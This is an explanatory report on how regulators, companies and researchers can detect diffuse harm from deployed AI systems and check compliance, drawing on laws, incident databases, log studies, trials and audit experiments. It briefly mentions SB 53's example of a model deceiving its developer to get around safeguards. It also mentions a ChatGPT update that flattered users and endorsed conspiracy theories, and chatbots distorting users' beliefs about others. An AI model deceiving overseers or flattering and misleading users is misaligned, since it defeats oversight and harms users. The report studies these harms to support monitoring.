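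The scheme applies to AI only when the service offering it is large enough. It covers a chatbot built into a very large social network, but it covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates it. When both laws cover an AI system, the amendment to the AI Act has the AI Office start its review from the platform's yearly assessment, countermeasures and audit. The European Union justifies this by the platforms' potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". A CV tool that three hundred employers use has no comparable yearly assessment, because its customers are companies and there are too few of them.

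### California's two laws

California passed two laws in 2025 that show the same contrast. SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Examples include an injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

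SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a chatbot's bad financial advice costs a million people $2,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, but they come from a million separate conversations, and the law doesn't list this kind of harm. SB 53 was never meant to cover such losses, and its narrow scope makes it easier for a developer to know what to report.

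SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they made such referrals. This reporting requirement is one of the few anywhere that produce a regular count of something closely tied to a particular harm.

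The referral count is hard to interpret, though. If an operator reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, it may have twice as many users, or it may have become better at recognising people in danger. The law doesn't require operators to include the number of users, so nobody can work out a referral rate from the report alone. An operator with poor detection will report fewer referrals and look safer. The report would be more useful if it included the number of active users and the results of a standard test of how many at-risk conversations the chatbot recognises.

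### Which duties cover gradual harm

Most of these duties concern events:

| Duty | Who has it | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, monitoring plan | Providers of high-risk systems | Events and trends, but mainly whether one system still complies | December 2027 or August 2028, on the likelier reading |
| AI Act, incident reports | The same providers | Events, and patterns that break fundamental-rights law | As above |
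| AI Act, deployer's monitoring | Deployers of high-risk systems | Mainly risks and incidents they notice | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, fundamental-rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Expected harm, before use | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Mainly events | Now |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Gradual harm, every year | Now |
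| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Events linked to catastrophic risk | Now |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A yearly count for one harm | First reports from July 2027 |

Deaths and stolen models are easier to write into reporting rules because a legislator can define them fairly precisely and a company can't easily deny afterwards that they happened. Growing dependence on chatbots has no agreed metric, so a duty to report it would be very hard to enforce.

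### What the incident databases contain

Because the law doesn't yet produce many reports, researchers rely mostly on public collections of AI incidents. Rao and colleagues list three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria, so their totals aren't comparable. Workshop participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

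A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian will get into the news, but a hiring model that wrongly rejects 160 people a year probably won't unless somebody investigates. Some of the people behind the AI Incident Database have asked how an incident database can record a harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". An incident record needs a date, a system and a victim, and gradual societal harm may have none of these in a usable form.

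In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz made the largest attempt to measure what companies miss. They took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480. For each incident, a program searched the text and other details for signs that the company had done what the AI Act, the NIST framework or the EU's data protection law calls for.

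Only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) became known through the company's own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 95%. In 77.1% of cases, there was no sign of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. There was also no sign of a report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to need one under Article 73.

We can't infer from these figures that companies miss 95% of the harm their systems cause, because the database is built on public reports and, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, probably lacks incidents resolved internally. Suppose companies find 900 of every 1,000 faults themselves and fix them quietly, so that only 5 of those become public. Outsiders find the other 100, and 95 of those get into the news. The database would then contain 100 incidents, 95% of them detected from outside, although the companies had caught 90% of the faults.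 The true share might be far lower than 90%, but we can't calculate it from public reports.

The 77.1% has other problems as a measure of compliance with Article 72, whose duties didn't apply to these companies when most of the incidents happened. The Act wasn't published until July 2024, and the sample isn't limited to the EU or to systems that would count as high-risk. The figure is better understood as a rough estimate of how often public accounts of an incident mention any monitoring.

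A company that followed the Act perfectly might still be counted as a failure, because providers don't have to publish their technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan, and the Act doesn't require authorities to publish incident reports. The results fit this explanation. In 57.5% of incidents there was evidence that the company had withdrawn or suspended the system, which journalists can see. There was evidence of continuous monitoring in only 9.4%, and of data protection impact assessments, which are usually internal documents, in 0.4%.

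The study's most striking comparison is partly circular. Of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective step a company can take. But the program that scored compliance used two inputs, the method of detection and words related to monitoring. An incident that a company found through its own monitoring was therefore likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The significance test rules out chance as the cause of the gap, but not the scoring method. The projection that better monitoring could raise compliance from under 10% to over 85% has the same flaw because it uses the same 24 cases.

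The finding that people outside the company usually bring public AI harms to light is sounder, because it holds even if we can't tell how many harms never become public. It supports Mumtaz and colleagues' recommendation to give independent auditors, civil society groups and affected people a formal role. Under the AI Act, anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can already complain to the authority. Equality bodies, which enforce equal-treatment law, can also obtain a company's documentation through that authority when they need it for their work. An equality body with ten complaints about one CV tool could therefore ask for the monitoring data on all the tool's applicants.

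### Under-reporting of drug side effects

The best evidence on how much reporting systems miss comes from drug safety, where doctors, patients and manufacturers have reported suspected side effects to authorities for decades. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the number of side effects researchers found or expected by other means, such as close monitoring of patients. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. For serious side effects, the median dropped to about 80% in general practice but remained about 95% in hospitals.

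Reports of side effects are useful for spotting a possible problem, but they are a poor measure of its size. At the median reporting rate of 6%, 100 side effects produce 6 reports. Multiplying the reports by 17 doesn't reliably give the true number, because the reporting rate changes. If reports of a side effect rise from 60 to 120, the harm may have doubled, or news coverage may have raised the reporting rate from 6% to 12%.

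AI incident reports will probably miss more than drug reports do. A doctor has medical training, examines the patient and usually knows which drugs the patient takes, but may still not suspect a drug if the side effect is common, such as a heart attack in an older patient. Most harms from a CV-screening tool are similarly hard to notice, because rejection is the normal result of a job application. The applicant also has no training and doesn't know how the tool treated anyone else. However, software can record every decision automatically, while doctors can't record every side effect, so a provider that analyses its logs could detect harm much better than a system that depends on complaints.

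Once authorities receive AI incident reports, researchers could estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two lists. Suppose authorities receive 200 reports in a year, a public database contains 100 incidents of the same kind, and 20 incidents appear in both. The authorities know about 20 of the 100 public incidents, or 20%. If they know about the same share of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.2 = 1,000, so 800 were not reported to them. This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. A news story may prompt a company to report, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The method would also miss any harm that is too gradual to appear on either list.

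Drug regulators receive periodic safety reports as well as reports of single cases. In the EU, the maker of a new medicine normally has to send one every six months at first and less often later. In it, the maker reassesses the medicine's overall risks and benefits and gives sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken it, so that the authority can compare the number of side effects with the number of patients. The AI Act has no equivalent for high-risk systems. The maker of a CV tool will have to collect performance data under its monitoring plan, but it won't have to send the results to anyone at regular intervals.

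## How can harm spread thinly across millions of people be detected?

Even if the law required chatbot makers to file regular safety reports, they would still need figures on harm to include. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of its users with a serious problem, such as compulsive use, from 1% to 1.2%. ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Among a billion people, ten million would have the problem anyway and the chatbot would add two million. Nobody could tell which cases the chatbot had caused, and few of those two million people would think to report an incident.

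Rao and colleagues found no agreed metrics for large-scale impacts such as harm spread thinly across millions of people. Even so, a company can look for such harm in its logs, an administrator can pool individual complaints, researchers can follow users for months, and outsiders can collect their own data.

### Searching the logs

A chatbot company has far too many conversations for people to read, so it uses a language model to sort them. It writes down what counts as a sign of the harm, checks the classifier against examples that people have labelled, and runs it on real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

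| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.15% of them is at least 1.2 million people.

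These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some people have psychosis or think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and some may get useful help from one. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would have to know how often the same people would have had these problems without ChatGPT, which it can't learn from the logs.

The logs record how the chatbot responded. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI wrote the guidelines itself, but also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 responses. The experts agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This is modest agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A classifier can't be much more reliable than the judgements people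 use to check it.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In a million conversations, it would give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

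Only about 8% of the flags (900 of 10,890) are correct, which is similar to the earlier example of screening for a rare disease. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote.

False alarms matter most when someone has to act on each flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. With the error rates above, reviewers would read 11 harmless conversations for every harmful one, invading the privacy of thousands of people who had done nothing unusual.

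A company that only wants to know the overall rate can correct for the classifier's errors:

estimated rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But if the company thinks the specificity is 99.1% instead of 99%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it thinks the specificity is 98.9%, the estimate falls below zero. To measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations.

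Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and found that 8.3% were harmful, the company could estimate that the classifier had correctly flagged about 0.09% of all conversations, give or take 0.02 points. That would be a minimum for the share of harmful conversations, because it would leave out those the classifier missed, about one in 10,000 of the conversations it didn't flag. This method also requires somebody to read private conversations, or users to donate theirs, and people who donate may not be typical.

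Changes over time are easier to measure than levels, but only if the classifier keeps making the same errors. If the true rate doubled to 0.2%, the number of flags would rise from 10,890 to 11,780. If the true rate stayed the same but a new model's warmer tone reduced the classifier's specificity to 98.9%, the number would rise to 11,889. The company could easily mistake one for the other. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones because its methods keep changing. It could also run each new classifier on old conversations, but it would have to keep those conversations longer.

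There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine tested theirs in live use, and 45 had no formal evaluation.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues used logs to look for a subtler harm, the loss of a user's own judgement. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for this harm. An example of severe potential is a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

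Researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed largely irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar summaries, so the researchers could study common patterns without reading anyone's chats.

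The most common severe problem, potential distortion of the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The rate for the whole service can therefore fall just because more programmers start using it.

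The distortions were most often about what someone else thought or felt, as when a chatbot declares that a user's partner is a narcissist. The partner may suffer much of the harm but is not part of the conversation, so the log contains only the user's side.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Users showed signs of having acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%, for example by regretting a message Claude had written for them. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets taking the chatbot's advice may never tell it so.

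That is plausible, but classification errors could push the figures the other way. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. On the four-level scale, this measure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study's confidence intervals reflect only sampling error, not these rating errors.

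Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of this harm, and training a model to maximise satisfaction could make the harm worse. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential appears to have risen between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether this reflects a change in the models, in how people used them, or in who left ratings.

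Privacy rules restricted the researchers to single conversations, which is the biggest limitation for detecting gradual harm. Someone who asks Claude to draft one difficult message a week may be unable to write one alone after a year, even though each conversation looks harmless.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial solution. The researchers used software to classify more than three million conversations without anyone reading them, linked the results to internal user numbers, and stored only the categories. This let them follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

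Long conversations can distort this kind of comparison. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, and one flag is enough to mark a whole conversation, it will wrongly mark about 1% of conversations with 10 messages and 18% of those with 200. Heavy users could then look more dependent partly because they talk for longer. Phang and colleagues warn of this bias, so they classified each platform conversation as a whole. But they covered only English, and logs don't show whether a user has stopped seeing friends or also talks to another company's chatbot.

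### Pooling individual reports

People who think a system has harmed them can report it, and an administrator can look for patterns in the reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether a group sends more than its share of the reports about a system. To use them, the administrator has to know each group's share of the people the system affects and choose a factor, β, for how much over-representation to tolerate.

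One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose women over 50 make up 10% of the applicants whom a hiring tool assesses, and β is 2. Each report is then a bet against the claim that these women send no more than 2 × 10% = 20% of the reports. The pot starts at 1. If every bet stakes half the pot, each report from the group multiplies the pot by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the pot is not expected to grow.

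If the group sends 40% of the reports, the pot grows by about 7% per report. Suppose the administrator tracks 20 groups and accepts a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The test then flags a group when its pot reaches 20 / 0.1 = 200, which would take about 75 reports at that rate. The researchers' version adjusts the stake as reports come in.

The administrator can check the result after every report, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test that often would make a false alarm much more likely.

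Dai and colleagues ran the betting test on past US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set to 2, the test flagged men aged 18–29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12–17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021, an administrator would have needed doctors' case reports to suggest it.

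A group can also be over-represented in reports because its members are more willing to complain. Dai and colleagues show that if a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and sends at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the population does, its risk is at least β / b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

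For a hiring tool, b could be almost anything. For example, a campaign that urged women over 50 to complain could triple their reporting rate. Over-representation by a factor of 2 would then not show that the tool harmed them more than others. The test also detects only unequal harm. If a chatbot made every group equally dependent, each group would send its usual share of the reports and the test would miss the harm.

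Drug regulators often compare products instead of groups. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect, divided by the same share for other drugs. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about its competitors. The ratio is 4% / 1% = 4. A common rule of thumb is to investigate if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the difference is statistically significant.

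If every chatbot encouraged delusions equally, the ratio would be 1. This calculation doesn't require the number of users, which companies may keep secret. But if an outage led to another 1,000 complaints about the first chatbot, its ratio would fall from 4 to 2 even though the chatbot was no safer.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) say they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Social media has sometimes served as an informal substitute. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse conspiracy theories. Many people posted examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But the flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation, and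 their posts brought no comparably quick response. OpenAI reported on its work on delusional beliefs that October.

Someone also has to look for patterns across the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in the complaints. Staff at the vaccine database do look for patterns, and have found several side effects that way.

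How well a reporting system works also depends on who runs it. A developer can fix a fault quickly but may ignore the reports. A hospital that uses an AI note-taker can't repair the software, but it can warn its doctors and press the supplier. An outside body has less information and no control over the software, but it can apply legal or public pressure. Whoever runs the reporting system needs details such as age, sex and medical history to find the affected group, but enough of these can identify the person who complained.

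### Following people over time

In 2019 NIST asked for advice on AI standards, and Berkeley's Center for Human Compatible AI proposed studies of users. Companies whose AI software had enough American users would have to pay an outside auditor to study its effects, for example over one month, one year, three years and ten years. The auditor would measure whether people regretted using the software or couldn't stop, whether their memory, attention or literacy changed, and how well they got on with others. If a company could randomly choose who saw an advertisement, for example, the auditor could measure causation as well as correlation.

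The centre also wanted companies to publish the possible side effects of their products on individuals and society, much as builders file environmental impact reports. It argued that developers understand their products earlier and better than outsiders do. Another proposal dealt with publishing research that others could misuse.

The time spans were only an illustration, and a ten-year result would come far too late to fix a model that a company replaces within months. But people's habits can outlast the model that created them, and one month is too short to show whether someone is losing a skill.

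The best-known trial so far is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or free conversation topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so both changes could be due to holidays or the season.

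People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, so heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may use it more.

The comparison between voice and text has a related problem. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who talks for six minutes is a keener user than average in the text group but about average in the engaging-voice group, so the adjustment partly undoes the benefit of assigning people at random.

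Rare harms require far larger trials. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting the rise from 1% to 1.2% at the start of this section would take about 43,000 people per group. Fang and colleagues had about 109 per condition. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take only about 2,300 per group, and detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in average loneliness would take about 1,600. But a chatbot might slightly help most people and seriously harm a few, and the average would then improve.

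A company with a billion users can easily enroll 86,000 people in an experiment that gives a new feature to a random half and withholds it from the rest. A standard could require such experiments for features that seem likely to create dependence. The company would still have to ask people about their lives outside the app, and those who agree to answer intimate questions may differ from those who refuse.

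Two other trials compared people who used the chatbot or tool under study with people who did not. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the comparison group played word games. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a tool designed to support students' mental health. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues covered a longer period in *Living with AI Companions* (2026). They surveyed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later.

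| Study | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Loneliness fell slightly overall, but heavier users were lonelier |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | One semester | A control group | Loneliness fell faster with the tool |
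| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | None, only lighter and heavier users | Sustained social use went with lower well-being |

The trials do not support the idea that all regular chatbot use makes people lonely. But they are too short to rule out gradual harm, and results from a tool built to improve mental health are weak evidence about an app built to keep people talking.

Zhang and colleagues cover a more relevant period, but only 439 of their 1,182 participants (37%) answered the second survey. If a trial that needed 43,000 people per group lost the same share, it would have to start with about 116,000 per group. People whose lives had got much worse, or who had stopped using the app, may also have been less likely to reply.

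The links between chatbot use and lower well-being were small. Initial use one standard deviation more intense than average was associated, through continued use, with later well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower. Most of the link between use and well-being seemed to come from users spending less time with other people in person. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot.

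### Measuring from outside

Outsiders can sometimes collect the data without the company's help. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers used Mozilla's browser extension RegretsReporter to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Dai and colleagues report that YouTube's recommendations led to a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. Another project, FairFare, pools ride-hailing drivers' pay records, and its figures have influenced legislation.

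People who install the RegretsReporter browser extension probably already regret some of the videos they have watched, so their reports can't show how common regret is among all users. The reports are more useful for comparing recommended videos with others that the same people watched. Privacy also limits this method, because an extension that records what volunteers see may also record their health worries or political views.

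The owner of a shared channel can measure what enters it, as Deezer does with AI-generated music. Researchers can also use public posts. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An observer could have spotted this trend almost as it happened. But people choose what to post, so the trend doesn't show how many users were relying on ChatGPT for these purposes.

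Surveys can cover every product at once. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. They calculate from it that about 20% of those users spend at least as much time with AI as with friends. Repeating the survey every year would show whether companions were becoming more central to teenagers' lives, but not why. People also can't answer survey questions about a hiring tool they have never heard of.

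Williams and Scurrell also suggest measuring how well people perform a task without AI. A research body could give a national sample the same kind of writing test every year and compare heavy chatbot users with light ones. This would measure the loss of skill directly, which the logs can't do, although it couldn't attribute the loss to any particular chatbot.

### Who holds the data

The evidence of a harm is often split among several organisations. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, distinguish companies that host models, companies that build applications on them, users of the applications, and people whom the use affects. For a CV-screening tool that runs on someone else's language model, the split might look like this:

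| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the model | Which software companies use it, and how much | What happens to applicants |
| Maker of the CV tool | Its scores and recommendations | Whom employers hired |
| Employer | Its own interviews and hires | The same person's results elsewhere |
| Applicant | Their own rejections | Whether software caused them, and how others fared |

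To find people whom a hiring tool rejects everywhere they apply, someone has to link records across employers. The tool's vendor may be able to do this, and the vendor's records made it possible in the pymetrics study. If the employers had used tools from five vendors, someone would have had to match applicants' names or email addresses across all five, which would have created a sensitive database of failed job applications.

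Stein and Dunlop note that privacy and competition make hosts reluctant to share even basic information about who uses their models. Published figures can also omit important uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, so its data exclude an employer that screens CVs through a business account.

Other industries share such data routinely. The UK's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. Makers of CV tools could similarly send a regulator the number of applicants and recommendations by group and type of job. A regular supply of these totals would let the regulator notice a problem before anyone complained, whereas the legal rights of access described in the previous section mostly depend on a particular investigation or research project.

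Chatbots are harder to monitor because the useful information is in the conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. A regulator could instead specify the classifier and the sampling method, and receive only the totals and the error-check results. It would still have to trust the company to run the classifier on the right conversations.

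### Models that run elsewhere

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer then receives no logs to classify and can't invite the user to join a study. Download counts don't help much, since one copy may serve a million customers and another may never run. Users can also retrain the model, so test results for the original may not apply to their version.

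Some use of open-weight models is still visible. A company that offers a companion app based on one has the conversations even though the model's developer doesn't, and a monitoring duty could apply to that company. A cloud host may know which customers run the model. The main gap is private use on people's own machines, where monitoring every conversation would require software that spies on them.

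This gap can make the figures for hosted chatbots misleading. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million conversations are harmful, and the service then introduces stricter safeguards. If half of the harmful conversations move to private models, the measured rate drops from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the amount of harm is the same. Surveys and long-term studies can still detect this harm because they follow people instead of products. Pooled reports can also detect it if people outside the conversation can submit them and know which model was involved.

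## Who checks compliance, and when can the check be trusted?

Most of the figures that could reveal gradual harm come from the company whose product may be causing it. A chatbot maker runs a classifier on its own logs, and the vendor of a CV-screening tool calculates its own impact ratios. Before relying on those figures, a regulator needs to know who checked them, what the checker could see, and who paid for the check.

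### Four kinds of check

A company can assess itself, pay an accredited body for a certificate, undergo an independent audit, or submit its product to a government laboratory. An accredited body is a certifier whose competence a national authority has checked.

| | Who usually pays | What the checker can see | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-assessment** | The company | Everything | The company believes it complies |
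| **Certification by an accredited body** | The company | Documents, staff and a sample of records | The management system met the standard where the certifier looked |
| **Independent audit** | The company, or a university or foundation | Anything from public outputs to internal files | The auditor found no breach of the stated criteria with that access |
| **Government testing** | Mostly taxpayers | The product, run on the government's data | The product reached a certain score on a certain date |

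A product's maker knows it best but also has the most reason to pass it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different checkers typically get. A company's own staff have "white-box" access, so they can inspect the model's internals and training data. Outside researchers, who have the least to gain from a pass, usually have the least access. Theirs is "black-box", which means they can only send the system inputs and look at the outputs. Hired auditors come somewhere in between.

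Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, count an audit as third-party only if the auditor has no contract with the company, because a hired auditor may try to please the client. They criticise the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no right to the data needed for such audits, whereas the Digital Services Act at least gives approved researchers that right.

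Government testing can combine independence with reasonable access. *Role of Standards* (2024), by NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, gives the example of NIST, which has tested commercial face-recognition software since 2002 and publishes the results. Those results have shown that several vendors' products share differences in accuracy by race and gender. But such tests don't cover what a police officer does with a match.

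All four kinds of check need agreed criteria. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that without accepted standards, the word "audit" doesn't convey how much work the auditor did or how sure the auditor is. If a standard explains how to measure a risk but sets no limit, even an honest audit against it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

### What the AI Act requires

For a CV-screening tool, the AI Act requires only self-assessment. *EU AI Act conformity assessment* sets out the routes for high-risk systems:

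| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider applied harmonised standards | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the standards don't exist or the provider didn't apply them | A notified body |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Whoever the law on that product requires |

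Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of the self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks its own technical documentation to see whether the product complies, and verifies that its design process and post-release monitoring match that documentation. Nobody else has to review this before the product goes on sale, although an authority can inspect it later.

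A notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that would specify the evidence an assessor needs for each requirement, so that different notified bodies reach consistent results.

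Under the rule for biometrics, a face-recognition company needs an outside assessor until the standards exist, and can then do without one. This makes sense if a standard is too precise for the provider to interpret in its own favor, but much less sense if it lets the provider choose its own limits, as the draft standard on quality management does.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that needs a notified body can generally choose any of them. The main exception is that a public authority assesses systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. In other cases, the company chooses and pays its own assessor, and there is good evidence that this can affect the audit.

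### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures its air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

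Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

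- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

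The engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors there that they might. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
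| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with rechecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them.

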